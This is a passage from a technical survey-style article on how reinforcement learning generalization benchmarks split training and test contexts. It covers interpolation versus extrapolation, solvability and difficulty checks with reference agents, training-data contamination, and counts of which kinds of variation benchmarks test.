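| Torso density | 1000 | 750–1250 | 500–750 or 1250–1500 |
| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

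Hopper, a one-legged robot, has the same three factors. The other four environments are simpler. In CartPole, the force of the push and the length and mass of the pole vary. In MountainCar, the agent drives a car up a hill, and the car's mass and pushing force vary. In Acrobot, the agent must swing up a two-link arm whose length, mass and moment of inertia vary. In Pendulum, it must hold a single arm upright, and the arm's length and mass vary.

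Packer and colleagues measured the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached a fixed goal, such as walking 20 meters or balancing a pole for at least 195 steps. They preferred this to average return because a change in physics can alter the reward by itself. For instance, a heavier torso takes more energy to move, but the robot still has to walk the same distance.

The six algorithms were the standard A2C and PPO, and versions of each that added either EPOpt or RL². EPOpt eventually trains only on the worst tenth of episodes, so that the agent learns to handle hard contexts. RL² gives the agent a memory that lasts for two episodes, so that it can work out the current physics from experience. Packer and colleagues scored RL² agents on the second episode, after one practice episode in the same test context, so those results are not zero-shot in the sense of Kirk and colleagues. The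 practice did not seem to help. RL² with A2C had an average interpolation score of 46.32 when memory lasted for two episodes and 65.19 when it lasted for only one.

Each algorithm trained on D, R and E separately, and the researchers tested every resulting agent on all three, which gives nine success rates per environment. Writing DR for training on D and testing on R, they reduced the nine rates to three scores:

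$$\text{Default}=DD,\qquad \text{Interpolation}=RR,\qquad \text{Extrapolation}=\sqrt[3]{DR\times DE\times RE}$$

DR counts as extrapolation because an agent trained on D has met only one value of each factor, so any other value is outside its range. The averages over the six environments, in percent, were:

| Algorithm | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Feed-forward | 78.14 | 76.63 | 63.72 |
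| PPO | Feed-forward | 78.22 | 70.57 | 48.37 |
| EPOpt with A2C | Feed-forward | 2.46 | 7.68 | 2.35 |
| EPOpt with PPO | Feed-forward | 85.40 | 85.15 | 59.26 |
| RL² with A2C | Recurrent | 45.79 | 46.32 | 33.54 |
| RL² with PPO | Recurrent | 22.22 | 29.93 | 21.36 |

Packer and colleagues also ran the first four algorithms with recurrent networks, which have memory, unlike feed-forward networks. PPO performed much worse with recurrent networks, and its default score fell to 26.51.

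They concluded that the standard algorithms generalized better overall than the methods designed for generalization. EPOpt with PPO is an exception, with the highest interpolation score in the table, but it beat PPO only on Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper and did worse on the other three environments. The study is from 2018 and used small networks and algorithms that were older still, so its scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

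The averages also combine very different results across tasks. On HalfCheetah, feed-forward PPO's three scores were 96.62, 95.02 and 38.51, so it interpolated well but extrapolated poorly. On Hopper, it also had trouble with interpolation, scoring 85.54, 39.68 and 10.36. On Pendulum, it failed even in the default version.

On MountainCar, PPO scored higher in extrapolation (90.21) than in interpolation (84.12), the reverse of the expected order, and A2C showed the same pattern. Packer and colleagues mapped the rewards across the two factors and found that much of the extreme region was easy, because a strong push gets the car up the hill in a few steps. The labels describe where test values lie relative to training values, so an extrapolation test can still be easy.

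### What the extreme version leaves out

The extreme version, E, moves every factor out of range at once. With three factors, each value can be below, inside or above its training interval, which divides the space into 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 regions. One is the training box, and the other 26 surround it. E covers only the 8 regions at the corners. It leaves out the 6 regions where one factor is out of range and the 12 where two are.

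The test therefore never includes a robot with unusually stiff joints but normal power and a normal torso, although a single worn part seems more likely than three simultaneous faults. If an agent fails in E, the researchers can't tell which factor caused the failure. E also covers a smaller share of the surrounding regions as factors are added, from 4 of 8 with two factors to 32 of 242 with five.

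The extrapolation score has a similar problem, because it mixes agents trained on a single context with agents trained on a range. Suppose one algorithm has success rates of 80%, 20% and 60% on DR, DE and RE, and another has 60%, 20% and 80%. Both score about 46. But someone who plans to train a robot on a range of floors and then use it on more extreme ones would choose the second algorithm, because RE measures that case.

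Because R is a complete box, none of the three scores measures combinatorial interpolation. The scores also leave out a test that Packer and colleagues ran, training on E and testing on R, in which every factor's test value lies in the gap between its two training intervals.

### Systematicity and productivity

In research on language, *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) describes five ways to test whether a neural network builds the meaning of a sentence from its parts. Two of them correspond to relations between training and test values.

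Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" should also understand "brown cat." To test this, Hupkes and colleagues choose two words that appear only separately in the training data, then present them together. The combination also has to be plausible given the rest of the training text. Kirk and colleagues match systematicity with combinatorial interpolation. In their example, an agent that has learned the basics of block stacking has to stack the blocks in new arrangements.

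Productivity is the ability to handle examples longer than those in training. Hupkes and colleagues test it by training on shorter sequences and testing on longer ones. Kirk and colleagues match it with extrapolation along ordinal factors, for example to a stack of blocks taller than any in training.

The match is good for numbers of objects, since a taller stack consists of familiar blocks and familiar moves. It is weaker for physical quantities. A robot trained on floors with friction 0.5 can't handle a floor with friction 0.1 by repeating what it knows, because the new floor isn't a combination of familiar ones. Results on longer tasks may therefore provide little evidence about performance on slippery floors, even though both involve extrapolation along an ordinal factor.

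Extrapolation along a cardinal factor fits neither idea. The closest of the five is substitutivity, which means replacing one part with an equivalent. An agent that stacks red blocks should also be able to stack blue ones if it understands that color doesn't affect how blocks fall. This works only when the new value is equivalent to an old one, so it wouldn't apply to a block made of ice.

### Which relations are harder

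Kirk and colleagues propose an order of difficulty, which they credit to Ke and colleagues (2021). From easiest to hardest, it runs:

1. interpolation along ordinal factors
2. new combinations that involve cardinal factors
3. extrapolation along ordinal factors
4. extrapolation along cardinal factors

They add that a test gets harder as more factors extrapolate or combine in new ways, and easier as training covers more contexts or a wider range. This gives only a partial order, which doesn't determine whether extrapolating slightly in three factors is harder than extrapolating far in one.

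The case for this order of difficulty is mostly theoretical. A policy that changes smoothly will probably act sensibly between two training values. Beyond them, training gives us no particular reason to expect correct behavior, and for a new cardinal value there isn't even a trend to extrapolate. Kirk and colleagues therefore expect standard methods to fail at the harder end, and think success there will need prior knowledge, strong assumptions built into the method, or adaptation during the episode.

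For ordinal factors, Packer and colleagues found that the average extrapolation score was lower than the average interpolation score in all ten pairings of algorithm and network. But part of the difference comes from the design, because they chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E. The scores also compare different training sets, since two of the three rates in the extrapolation score come from agents trained on a single context.

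Benjamins and colleagues found no reliable combinatorial interpolation in CartPole. Both of their factors were ordinal, so their results have no bearing on the second and fourth places in the order, which involve cardinal factors.

The order also has exceptions. A robot that navigates by laser scanner doesn't detect wall color, so this cardinal extrapolation is easier than almost any change in friction. The order is best treated as a rough expectation for factors that matter to the task and have similar effects on it. Even for those factors it can fail, as it does in MountainCar.

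### The objection from high dimensions

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that interpolation, under the convex hull definition, almost never happens in practice when data has many dimensions. Images are one example, since each pixel is a dimension.

This happens because almost all points in a high-dimensional space lie near the boundary, where training data rarely surround them. A central cube with 90% of the full cube's width contains 73% of the volume in three dimensions, but less than 0.003% in 100 dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) made the same point a year earlier, and noted that it holds even when training and test data come from the same distribution.

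Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that puts a number on this. For N training points spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions, where d is large, a new point will almost certainly lie outside the hull unless

$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion points. They found the same pattern in real images and in the internal features of an image-recognition network. With 10 of the network's 512 features, 90% to 95% of test images lay inside the hull of the training images, depending on the dataset. With 30 features, only 0% to 14% did. They conclude that the distinction, as usually defined, does not predict how well a model generalizes, since such networks work well anyway.

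If this applied to the warehouse robot, every new camera image would count as extrapolation, including images from the building where it trained. Every test would get the same label, so the label would be useless for telling tests apart.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replies that counting pixels or features overstates how many dimensions matter. He trained a second network to compress an image classifier's 128 features into a few numbers and then restore them. Between 4 and 8 numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and in that smaller space nearly all test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images.

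This doesn't fully settle the dispute. Balestriero and colleagues had already warned that compression can make points outside the hull look as if they were inside it. They used eight common methods to flatten the corners of a many-dimensional cube into two dimensions. None of the corners lies within the hull of the others, but the flattened versions suggested far more interpolation than there was. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that image classification still needs significant extrapolation in a space of 64 features.

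Controllable environments allow a simpler reply. They come with a list of factors, so the researcher doesn't have to discover a hidden space behind the images. The warehouse has four factors, and a test floor with friction 0.6 lies between the training values of 0.4 and 0.8 regardless of how many pixels the camera has. This relation describes the test and leaves open how the network processes it.

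A long list of factors could bring the problem back. If 50 shelves each have two coordinates, the layout alone has 100 factors, and nearly every new layout would lie outside the convex hull. The product of the ranges copes better, because it checks each coordinate separately. The researcher should still use the ranges from which the environment draws its values, not the highest and lowest values that happened to occur. If training includes N layouts and the environment draws each coordinate independently, the chance that a new layout from the same source lies within all d observed ranges is

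$$\left(\frac{N-1}{N+1}\right)^{d}$$

With 200 training layouts and 100 independent coordinates, only about 37% of new layouts from the same distribution fall within the training range on every coordinate. The other 63% would count as extrapolation merely because, for example, one shelf stood slightly further left than in any training layout.

Bonnasse-Gahot also compared two predictors of whether his networks would classify an image correctly. Distance to the nearest training image worked better than whether the image lay inside the hull. This result comes from image classifiers and may not carry over to agents, but it fits common sense. Floors at 0.39 and 0.1 are both outside a training range of 0.4 to 0.8, but there is little reason to expect the same result on both. Authors should report how far a test value is from the nearest training value along with the label.

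### The choice of factors

Researchers who use factors instead of pixels must still decide what the factors are. Suppose training used red and yellow walls and the test uses orange ones. If wall color is a list of names, orange is a new cardinal value and the test is extrapolation. If the researcher records hue as a number, orange lies between red and yellow and the test is interpolation. Floor materials work the same way, since "rubber, concrete, ice" is an unordered list but their friction coefficients have an order.

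Bonnasse-Gahot gives a geometric example of the same problem. A stimulus varies along a line, and two artificial neurons each respond most strongly at a different point on it. Test stimuli that fall between two training stimuli on the line are inside the training hull. But when he plots the two neurons' responses against each other, the line becomes a curve, and all the test points lie outside the straight segment joining the training points.

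Combining factors can change the answer even when everyone uses the product of the ranges. Consider the friction and gravity example again, with a robot that locks its wheels to stop on a level floor. From speed v, it slides a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2fg}$$

With friction and gravity as separate factors, the tests (0.8, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5) are both combinatorial interpolation. But friction and gravity affect the slide only through their product, so a researcher could reasonably replace them with one factor, grip, equal to f × g, which ranges from 0.5 to 1 in training. The first test then has a grip of 0.64 and becomes ordinary interpolation, because the robot slides exactly as it would with friction 0.64 and normal gravity. The second has a grip of 0.25 and becomes extrapolation, with a slide twice as long as the longest in training.

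Neither list of factors is right for every task. If the robot also lifts parcels, gravity affects their weight but floor friction does not, so a list containing only grip would omit the changes in weight that the robot has to handle.

Benjamins and colleagues may have seen a case like this in CartPole. When they varied gravity together with pole length, the agent without context information did much better than when they varied the update interval. They suspect the two effects cancel out. A longer pole tips more slowly and stronger gravity makes it tip faster, so a context with new values for both may behave like one the agent encountered in training. Before calling such a test extrapolation, a researcher should check whether the task depends on each factor separately or only on a combination of them, and should publish the raw training and test values so that others can repeat the check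 with different factors.

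## Checking that a split can be classified and solved

Comparing test values with training values requires knowing both, and sometimes only the developer does. Even when both are known, a low test score doesn't always mean the agent generalizes badly. The test task may be impossible with the information the agent receives, or it may be harder than the training task. Researchers can catch these problems with four checks.

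### Are the factors known?

When a program builds each warehouse from a random seed, the seed is only a label. The properties of warehouse 42 don't necessarily fall between those of 41 and 43, so a researcher who has only the seeds can't tell which components changed or whether a test warehouse lies inside the training range.

Kirk and colleagues describe three protocols for such environments, which differ only in the number of training seeds:

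- **One seed:** The agent trains on a single seed and faces the full range in testing. Kirk and colleagues found no purely seed-generated benchmark that does this, probably because it is so difficult.
- **A small set:** The agent trains on a limited number of seeds and faces the full range in testing. It can memorize the training levels, and the test reveals whether it has.
- **The full set:** The agent trains on every seed except a few that the researchers hold out for testing. This tests for little beyond memorization, but Kirk and colleagues would still make it the default throughout reinforcement learning, in place of testing on the training environment.

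Procgen uses a small set of training levels, and the number depends on the difficulty setting. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) recommend the standard 200 levels and 25 million training steps for the easy setting. The hard setting has 500 levels and 200 million steps, and needs about eight times the computing power. They chose 500 levels because agents begin to generalize at around that number. A paper that reports a Procgen score should therefore name the setting.

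Each Procgen seed determines a level's layout, its artwork, and where and when objects and enemies appear. If an agent does worse on test levels, the cause could be new artwork (observation variation), a new layout (initial-state variation) or an unfamiliar combination of the two. The relation to training is also unclear, because a new level may have some hidden factor outside the range of the training levels. Each cell of the taxonomy pairs one component with one relation, such as dynamics with extrapolation, so the score doesn't belong to any single cell. It is a useful measure of how well an agent handles new levels from a familiar source, but it provides little evidence of how the agent would handle a change in dynamics, such as slippery floors.

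This check fails when researchers can list a paper's seeds but not the factor values each seed produces. They can then label the generated levels or rewrite the generator to expose its settings, though Kirk and colleagues warn that this takes significant effort. For new benchmarks, they recommend combining generated levels with controllable factors. Obstacle Tower, a 3D game, generates its floor layouts but lets the researcher control their appearance. In MiniHack, a researcher can specify a whole task in a description language or leave any part of it to the generator.

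With such an environment, a researcher can change one factor and keep everything else the same. Suppose a robot trained with white walls succeeds 80% of the time in its training warehouses. In 1,000 new warehouses, it succeeds 70% of the time with white walls and 52% with green ones. The 10-point drop from 80% to 70% comes from the new warehouses. The further 18-point drop comes from the wall color, because the layouts are the same in both tests, and is classified as observation variation with extrapolation.

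### Can one policy succeed in every context?

Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, argue that every benchmark should have a single policy that is optimal in all its training and test contexts. Image classification meets this condition almost automatically, because a picture of a dog is never correctly labeled "cat". In reinforcement learning, however, the same observation can require different actions in different contexts.

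Suppose the robot reaches a junction and makes one turn, which ends the episode. In half the contexts the parcel belongs on the left, and in the other half on the right. The camera image is the same in both cases, and nobody tells the robot the goal. If its policy turns left with probability p, its average success rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p+\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

No policy can average above 50%, however long it trains. A reader who didn't know this might blame the learning algorithm.

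An uneven mix of contexts can also create a misleading generalization gap. If left is correct in 70% of training contexts, the best policy always turns left and succeeds 70% of the time. If left is correct in only 30% of test contexts, the same policy scores 30%. The gap is 40 points, even though the agent learned everything its inputs allowed.

Irpan and Song's main example is a simulated robot whose gravity or friction differs between contexts. The robot observes only its joint positions and velocities, and a single reading doesn't reveal the gravity. A policy without memory must therefore respond to that reading the same way under low and high gravity, even when the best actions differ. The memoryless policy with the highest average return may satisfy an engineer who wants a robust robot, but it may do worse in each context than a policy made for that context alone.

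*Contextualize Me* measured this kind of loss in two simple control tasks. It compared a general agent, trained on many pole lengths without being told the length, with specialist agents that each trained on one length. The general agent scored at least 30 reward points lower. Missing information may not explain the whole gap, because the general agent also had to learn many tasks instead of one. Training another agent on every length, with the length as an input, would separate the two causes.

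One remedy is to show the agent the context. With a shelf number or some other description of the goal, the robot could make the right turn every time. Hidden physical parameters are harder to provide, but Irpan and Song describe a method that trains a policy with their true values and then, during testing, uses a second model to estimate them from recent observations and actions.

The other remedy is to let the agent adapt within the episode. Irpan and Song cite an experiment in which a policy with memory, trained under varying physics, learned to represent the physical parameters in its internal state. Memory helps only if the agent gets useful evidence in time to act on it. The robot at the one-turn junction never does, but if it could turn back after a mistake, it would find the right shelf on the second try.

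Searching for a hidden goal can still take a long time. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) analyzes a case in which an agent that can't observe the goal has to visit each possible location in turn. Suppose a robot's goal is equally likely to be any of ten shelves, each 20 steps from the start and from every other shelf. The robot needs 20 steps if it knows the goal and an average of 110 if it has to search.

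Whether a benchmark passes this check therefore depends on the agent's inputs and memory, and authors should report both. They should also check that each context is solvable, since a level generator might put the goal behind a solid wall. Procgen's designers believe more than 99% of its levels are solvable, but they don't guarantee it.

### Is the test condition simply harder?

To find out, researchers can train a second agent under the test condition, using the same method and the same amount of training. Let π be the original agent's policy and ρ the policy of this reference agent. The generalization gap then splits into two parts:

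$$\underbrace{R(\pi,C_{\text{train}})-R(\rho,C_{\text{test}})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}+\underbrace{R(\rho,C_{\text{test}})-R(\pi,C_{\text{test}})}_{\text{loss from training elsewhere}}$$

The first part estimates how much harder the test condition is for this learning method. The second estimates how much performance the original agent lost by training under other conditions. The reference agent should train on other contexts drawn from the test condition, such as new layouts with the same slippery floor. If it trains on the exact test contexts, it may memorize them and make the original agent look worse than it is.

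Farebrother and colleagues used a reference agent in their Freeway experiment. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, did the same for several Atari games, which they altered by overwriting values in the game's memory. Some of their average scores were:

| Change to the game | Original agent, original game | Original agent, changed game | Reference agent, changed game | Difference in difficulty | Loss from training elsewhere |
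|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the player can punch with only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 8.7 | 80.3 |
| Pong: the opponent stands still after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −2.1 | 30.7 |
| Frostbite: the ice blocks stop moving | 313 | 265 | 991 | −678 | 726 |
| Kangaroo: the enemies disappear | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 1,838 | 0 |

In Boxing, greater difficulty explains only about a tenth of the drop. In Frostbite, the reference agent scored 991, which suggests that the change made the game much easier and the original agent failed to benefit. The generalization gap is just 48 points, which on its own would make the original agent seem to cope well.

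This control fails on Kangaroo, where the formula attributes the entire drop to difficulty even though removing the enemies makes the game safer. Human players averaged 12,200 points in the changed game and 2,344 in the original. The reference agent scored zero because it never found the rewards it needed to learn from. When a reference agent fails completely, researchers need other evidence that the task is solvable.

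Human players can provide such evidence. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested people on changed versions of 15 Atari games, most of them meant to be easier than the originals. The participants practiced the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played 15 minutes of each version for a score. Their scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. The most robust deep learning agent, IMPALA, still lost more than half its performance in 10 of them. Greater difficulty for humans therefore can't explain most of the failures. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the participants could keep learning while they played the changed game and the agents could not.

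In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to answer questions with a search engine. An agent trained on easy questions got 82.7% of easy questions right but only 16.9% of hard ones. An agent trained on hard questions got only 19.4% of the hard ones right, so failure to generalize from easy questions accounts for just 2.5 points of the 65.8-point gap.

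Xi and colleagues also trained an agent in each of five environments and tested it in all five, so every test had a reference agent. An agent trained in a simple grid world succeeded at 4.5% of household tasks. Difficulty doesn't explain this failure, because an agent trained on the household tasks succeeded at 91.8%. The underlying language model scored 13.2% before any reinforcement learning, so training in the grid world made it worse at household tasks.

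A reference agent's score isn't an upper limit. In a crafting game, Xi and colleagues' smaller model solved 49.4% of hard tasks after training on easy ones, but only 42.2% after training on hard ones. The second part of the formula is negative in such cases.

Researchers can also use a planner, a program that knows the rules and searches for good actions. *Tape* (Pan, 2026) uses a puzzle made of a row of 32 black or white squares. The agent flips one square per step, and a hidden rule then updates each square based on its color and the colors of its two neighbors. The agent has 32 steps to turn the whole row white. Testing uses new rules, so only the dynamics change.

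Learning agents solved about 6% to 8% of puzzles with training rules and 4% to 6% with new ones. These scores look less poor beside that of a planner that knew the rules but had a limited search budget, which solved only 18.7% of the test puzzles. The planner's score isn't an upper limit, because a method that inferred the rule during play solved 20.2%. The new rules may also be harder than the training rules, since 22 of the 30 produce chaotic patterns.

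Pan then trained agents on one rule at a time. They nearly always succeeded under two of the six rules he chose but had a success rate of 0% under the other four. If an agent trained on different rules fails under one of those four, its failure isn't evidence of poor generalization. The puzzles may still be solvable, though. One of the four, rule 204, leaves every square as it is, so an agent could win by flipping the black squares one by one, but the agents didn't learn to do this.

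### Is the training set known?

Researchers know everything a robot trained on if it learned from scratch, but many recent agents start from a language or vision model pretrained on a huge collection of text, images or robot recordings. A robot's reinforcement learning might include no cups, while its pretraining data might include thousands of pictures of them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that even an "unseen cup" may resemble pretraining examples. A test with that cup could be extrapolation relative to the reinforcement learning data but interpolation relative to all the training data.

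Outsiders often can't determine whether a test is new to a model, because developers may keep their training data private and the datasets can be too large to inspect. Even with full access, someone still has to decide how similar a training example must be before a test no longer counts as new. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) notes that huge, weakly curated datasets make it hard to define transfer or tell whether a model has generalized to a new domain.

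Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that this uncertainty had distorted conclusions about reinforcement learning. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. On a newer benchmark, both rates were 0%. Wu and colleagues concluded that Qwen's pretraining data included test problems.

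Reinforcement learning with random rewards also raised Qwen's score on MATH-500, even though these rewards contain no information about mathematics. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Comparing a model's scores before and after reinforcement learning therefore isn't enough to rule out memorization, because the training may only improve its recall of answers it already knew.

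Removing exact copies of test questions from the training data can leave reworded versions behind. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched the training data of the language model Olmo 3 for text that matched benchmark questions in meaning but not necessarily in wording. About 4 items in 10,000 were such duplicates. When the researchers trained models on artificial duplicates at this rate, scores rose by 10 to 11 points on other questions from the same benchmark. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that developers can conceal this kind of contamination from tests for leaked questions.

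The best way to prevent a model from recalling specific answers is to write or generate new test items after its release, as Wu and colleagues did. New items don't necessarily test extrapolation, though, since a new arithmetic problem still combines familiar numbers and operations.

Researchers with access to the training data can search it for examples similar to a test task. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, automated this for robots that learn from demonstrations. Their software finds the demonstrations closest to the test task, and a vision-language model compares each one with the task. If a demonstration matches both the scene and the required movements, the task counts as familiar. If only the movements match, the task requires visual generalization. If no demonstration contains the required movements,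 the task requires behavioral generalization.

The best version of Gao and colleagues' method labeled 92.5% of pick-and-place tasks correctly, but no version exceeded 65% on folding a dress, where the differences were harder to see. The method also found scenes with people in the background that an earlier benchmark had labeled as familiar. It seems promising for auditing benchmarks, but its labels still need human review, and outsiders without the data can't use it.

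Another option is to limit comparisons to cases where the training data is known. *FlowEval* (2026) did this when it compared robot models on familiar and unfamiliar deployments. *Physical AI* recommends that authors report how well training covered each factor they make claims about, and describe the types of pretraining data used. If they don't know whether the pretraining data included a test condition, they should say so. They might write, "The robot handled no sacks during reinforcement learning, but we don't know whether its pretraining data included any."

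## Counting which changes benchmarks contain

The checks above apply to one split at a time. Finding out which kinds of change researchers test in general requires classifying many benchmarks. Kirk and colleagues classified 55 environments and aimed to be "fairly exhaustive," though they covered only environments with a single learning agent. The journal version of their survey appeared in January 2023, so the counts reflect the benchmarks available in the early 2020s.

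### The 55 environments

The survey's main table lists the components that can differ between contexts in each environment. Most environments vary more than one component, so the counts for each component add up to far more than the total of 55 environments.

| Component | Count in the survey's text | Count from the rows of its table | Vary only this component | Designed for zero-shot tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
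| Initial state | 42 | 43 | 9 | 34 |
| Observation | 29 | 29 | 10 | 24 |
| Reward | 20 | 21 | 0 | 14 |
| Dynamics | 19 | 19 | 1 | 12 |

The counts in the text and the table differ by one environment for both the initial state and the reward. The text also counts 34 environments that vary several components, while the table has 35, so the groups in the text add up to only 54. All three mismatches would be explained if the text omitted one environment that varies only the initial state and the reward. Eight environments fit that description, including Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm. The error is too small to affect any conclusion.

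The rows also show which components vary together. All 21 environments that vary the reward also vary the initial state. If an agent fails in one of them on a new goal in a new layout, the researcher can't tell which change caused the failure unless the goal can be changed while the layout stays fixed. Of the 19 environments that vary the dynamics, 17 also vary the initial state, and one, Noisy MuJoCo, also varies the observation. The table lists only one environment under dynamics alone, the Real-World RL suite (RWRL), which is a set of simulated control tasks with difficulties typical of real machines.

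RWRL is also one of ten environments that Kirk and colleagues mark as adaptable to zero-shot tests but not originally designed for them. Excluding these ten removes more than a third of the environments with dynamics variation and a third of those with reward variation, but only about a fifth of those with initial-state variation. None of the remaining 45 varies only the dynamics.

Four of the ten environments that vary only the observation are versions of the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies that an agent has to balance or move. They add distractions such as new colors or backgrounds to much the same tasks, so they provide less variety than four unrelated environments would.

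### Why some changes are rarer

Kirk and colleagues attribute the uneven counts mainly to how hard each kind of variation is to build. Designers can change how a simulator draws a scene, or rearrange the objects in it, without changing the physics, and a level generator can produce huge numbers of layouts. Varying the dynamics requires a simulator with adjustable physics.

Reward variation raises a different problem. If the warehouse robot has to deliver to a new shelf, the designer must decide how to tell it which one, because otherwise no single policy could succeed in every context. A list of shelf numbers, a picture of the target and a written instruction would each test a somewhat different ability.

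These reasons have little to do with how often each change occurs in practice. For example, worn wheels are common in real warehouses but hard to simulate. Kirk and colleagues regard changes in layout, dynamics and reward as at least as important as visual ones, and recommend building more benchmarks for reward variation in particular.

Designers may also leave out a component on purpose because it falls outside their research question. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces a benchmark for agents that must balance several rewards at once, such as speed and safety. It uses the four components of Kirk and colleagues but concentrates on the initial state and the dynamics. The paper gives little space to the other two, observation and reward. It argues that changing what the agent sees doesn't change the underlying problem, and that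 an agent with several objectives already has to cope with different rewards.

### What an environment permits and what researchers test

The table records what can vary in an environment, not what the environment's standard protocol tests or what researchers have run and published. For example, the warehouse simulator might have a friction setting that the standard protocol never varies, but a researcher might vary it anyway.

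Alchemy, a 3D game generated from seeds, illustrates the first difference. The table lists it under dynamics, reward and initial state, so it adds one to each of those three counts. But according to Kirk and colleagues, researchers commonly train on nearly all of its seeds, a protocol that tests for little beyond memorization. This usual protocol therefore doesn't isolate any of the three components.

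The control tasks of Packer and colleagues appear under both dynamics and initial state, but their published experiments belong only under dynamics because every factor they varied was physical, such as mass, length or friction.

Five environments appear under all four components, which suggests that a researcher could choose any of them to compare the four. Kirk and colleagues think only CausalWorld, a simulated robot that moves blocks, makes this easy. Each of the others has some obstacle:

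- CARL is a collection of environments, and no single one of them varies everything.
- XLand, a large set of 3D games, is not open source.
- MDP Playground has no way to tell the agent that the reward has changed.
- TextWorld consists of text adventures, where it is unclear what a change in observation would mean. Like MDP Playground, it would also need a lot of work before it had a meaningful test of all four.

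The table can also understate what is possible. It lists MiniHack only under initial state, even though its description language allows much more.

Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard when comparing their own library with six other systems. They count a component only if the system's creators reported results with it changed. The four components are observations, actions, transitions (the dynamics), and rewards or costs. Besides their own library, only Robust-Gymnasium, a suite of disturbed control and robotics tasks, has results for all four. Two systems have results for one component each, ODRL for dynamics and RoAd-RL for attacks on observations.

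Chen and colleagues credit RWRL with three of their four components, whereas Kirk and colleagues list it under dynamics alone. Part of the difference arises because Kirk and colleagues' definition of dynamics includes altered actions. But even after merging actions with transitions, any three of Chen and colleagues' components cover at least two of Kirk and colleagues'. The rest may come from disturbances such as step-by-step sensor noise, which doesn't distinguish one context from another if it is equally strong in every episode. The two tables therefore differ on whether RWRL tests observations, and a reader who wants to know has to look at the experiments.

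### The missing relation to training values

Combining the four components with the three relations (interpolation, combinatorial interpolation and extrapolation) makes 12 cells. The survey's table gives a total for each component but not for each relation, so the table alone can't show that anyone has tested a particular cell.

No table of environments could fully solve this, because the relation depends on the split. The table does have a column on the types of factors, however, and that column limits which relations are possible:

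| Factors in the environment | Number of environments |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 11 |
| Cardinal factors only | 13 |
| Seeds and cardinal factors | 3 |
| At least one ordered factor | 28 |

In the first group, the relation stays unknown unless someone recovers the factors behind the seeds. In the next two groups, a researcher can set only unordered factors, and so can test new combinations or new values but not extrapolation along an ordered scale. Only the 28 environments in the last group have an ordered factor that a researcher can set directly.

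Even for those 28, the column doesn't show which factors change which components. For the driving simulator MetaDrive, for example, the table lists cardinal factors, ordinal factors and seeds, along with variation in the dynamics and the initial state. It doesn't show which type of factor changes the dynamics, so a reader can't tell whether MetaDrive allows extrapolation in dynamics.

In a separate discussion of protocols, Kirk and colleagues found one clear pattern, that benchmarks training on a single context and testing on a wide variety of others concentrate on visual changes. Their examples are DMC-Remastered, the Distracting Control Suite and KitchenShift, in which a simulated robot works in a kitchen. With a single training context, any new value is extrapolation, so at least one cell, observation with extrapolation, has established tests. Beyond this pattern, Kirk and colleagues found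 it hard to group the protocols meaningfully because each had its own motivation.

### What researchers tested their methods on

A second part of the survey more closely reflects the experiments researchers ran. In two tables, Kirk and colleagues group methods for improving generalization by the kind of variation used to evaluate them. The tables contain 72 methods, counting closely related variants that share an entry as one. A method can appear under several kinds of variation.

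| Component | Share of 55 environments | Share of 72 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 43 (78%) | 33 (46%) |
| Observation | 29 (53%) | 27 (38%) |
| Dynamics | 19 (35%) | 25 (35%) |
| Reward | 21 (38%) | 8 (11%) |

The variation that environments permit differs most from the variation that methods are evaluated on in the case of reward. Slightly more environments permit changes in reward than in dynamics, but about three times as many methods are evaluated with changed dynamics as with changed reward. Reward tests in the early 2020s were therefore scarcer than you would expect from the environment counts. Building more environments with reward variation would not have been enough, because researchers made little use of the existing ones.

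Thirteen of the 25 dynamics entries and five of the eight reward entries come from one family of methods, in which the agent works out its current conditions from recent experience and adjusts. Of the other three reward entries, two come from methods that use pretrained language models to interpret instructions, and one comes from a planning method. None of the ten data augmentation methods, which train on altered copies of the agent's observations, has a reward entry, which makes sense because recoloring an image doesn't prepare an agent for a new goal.

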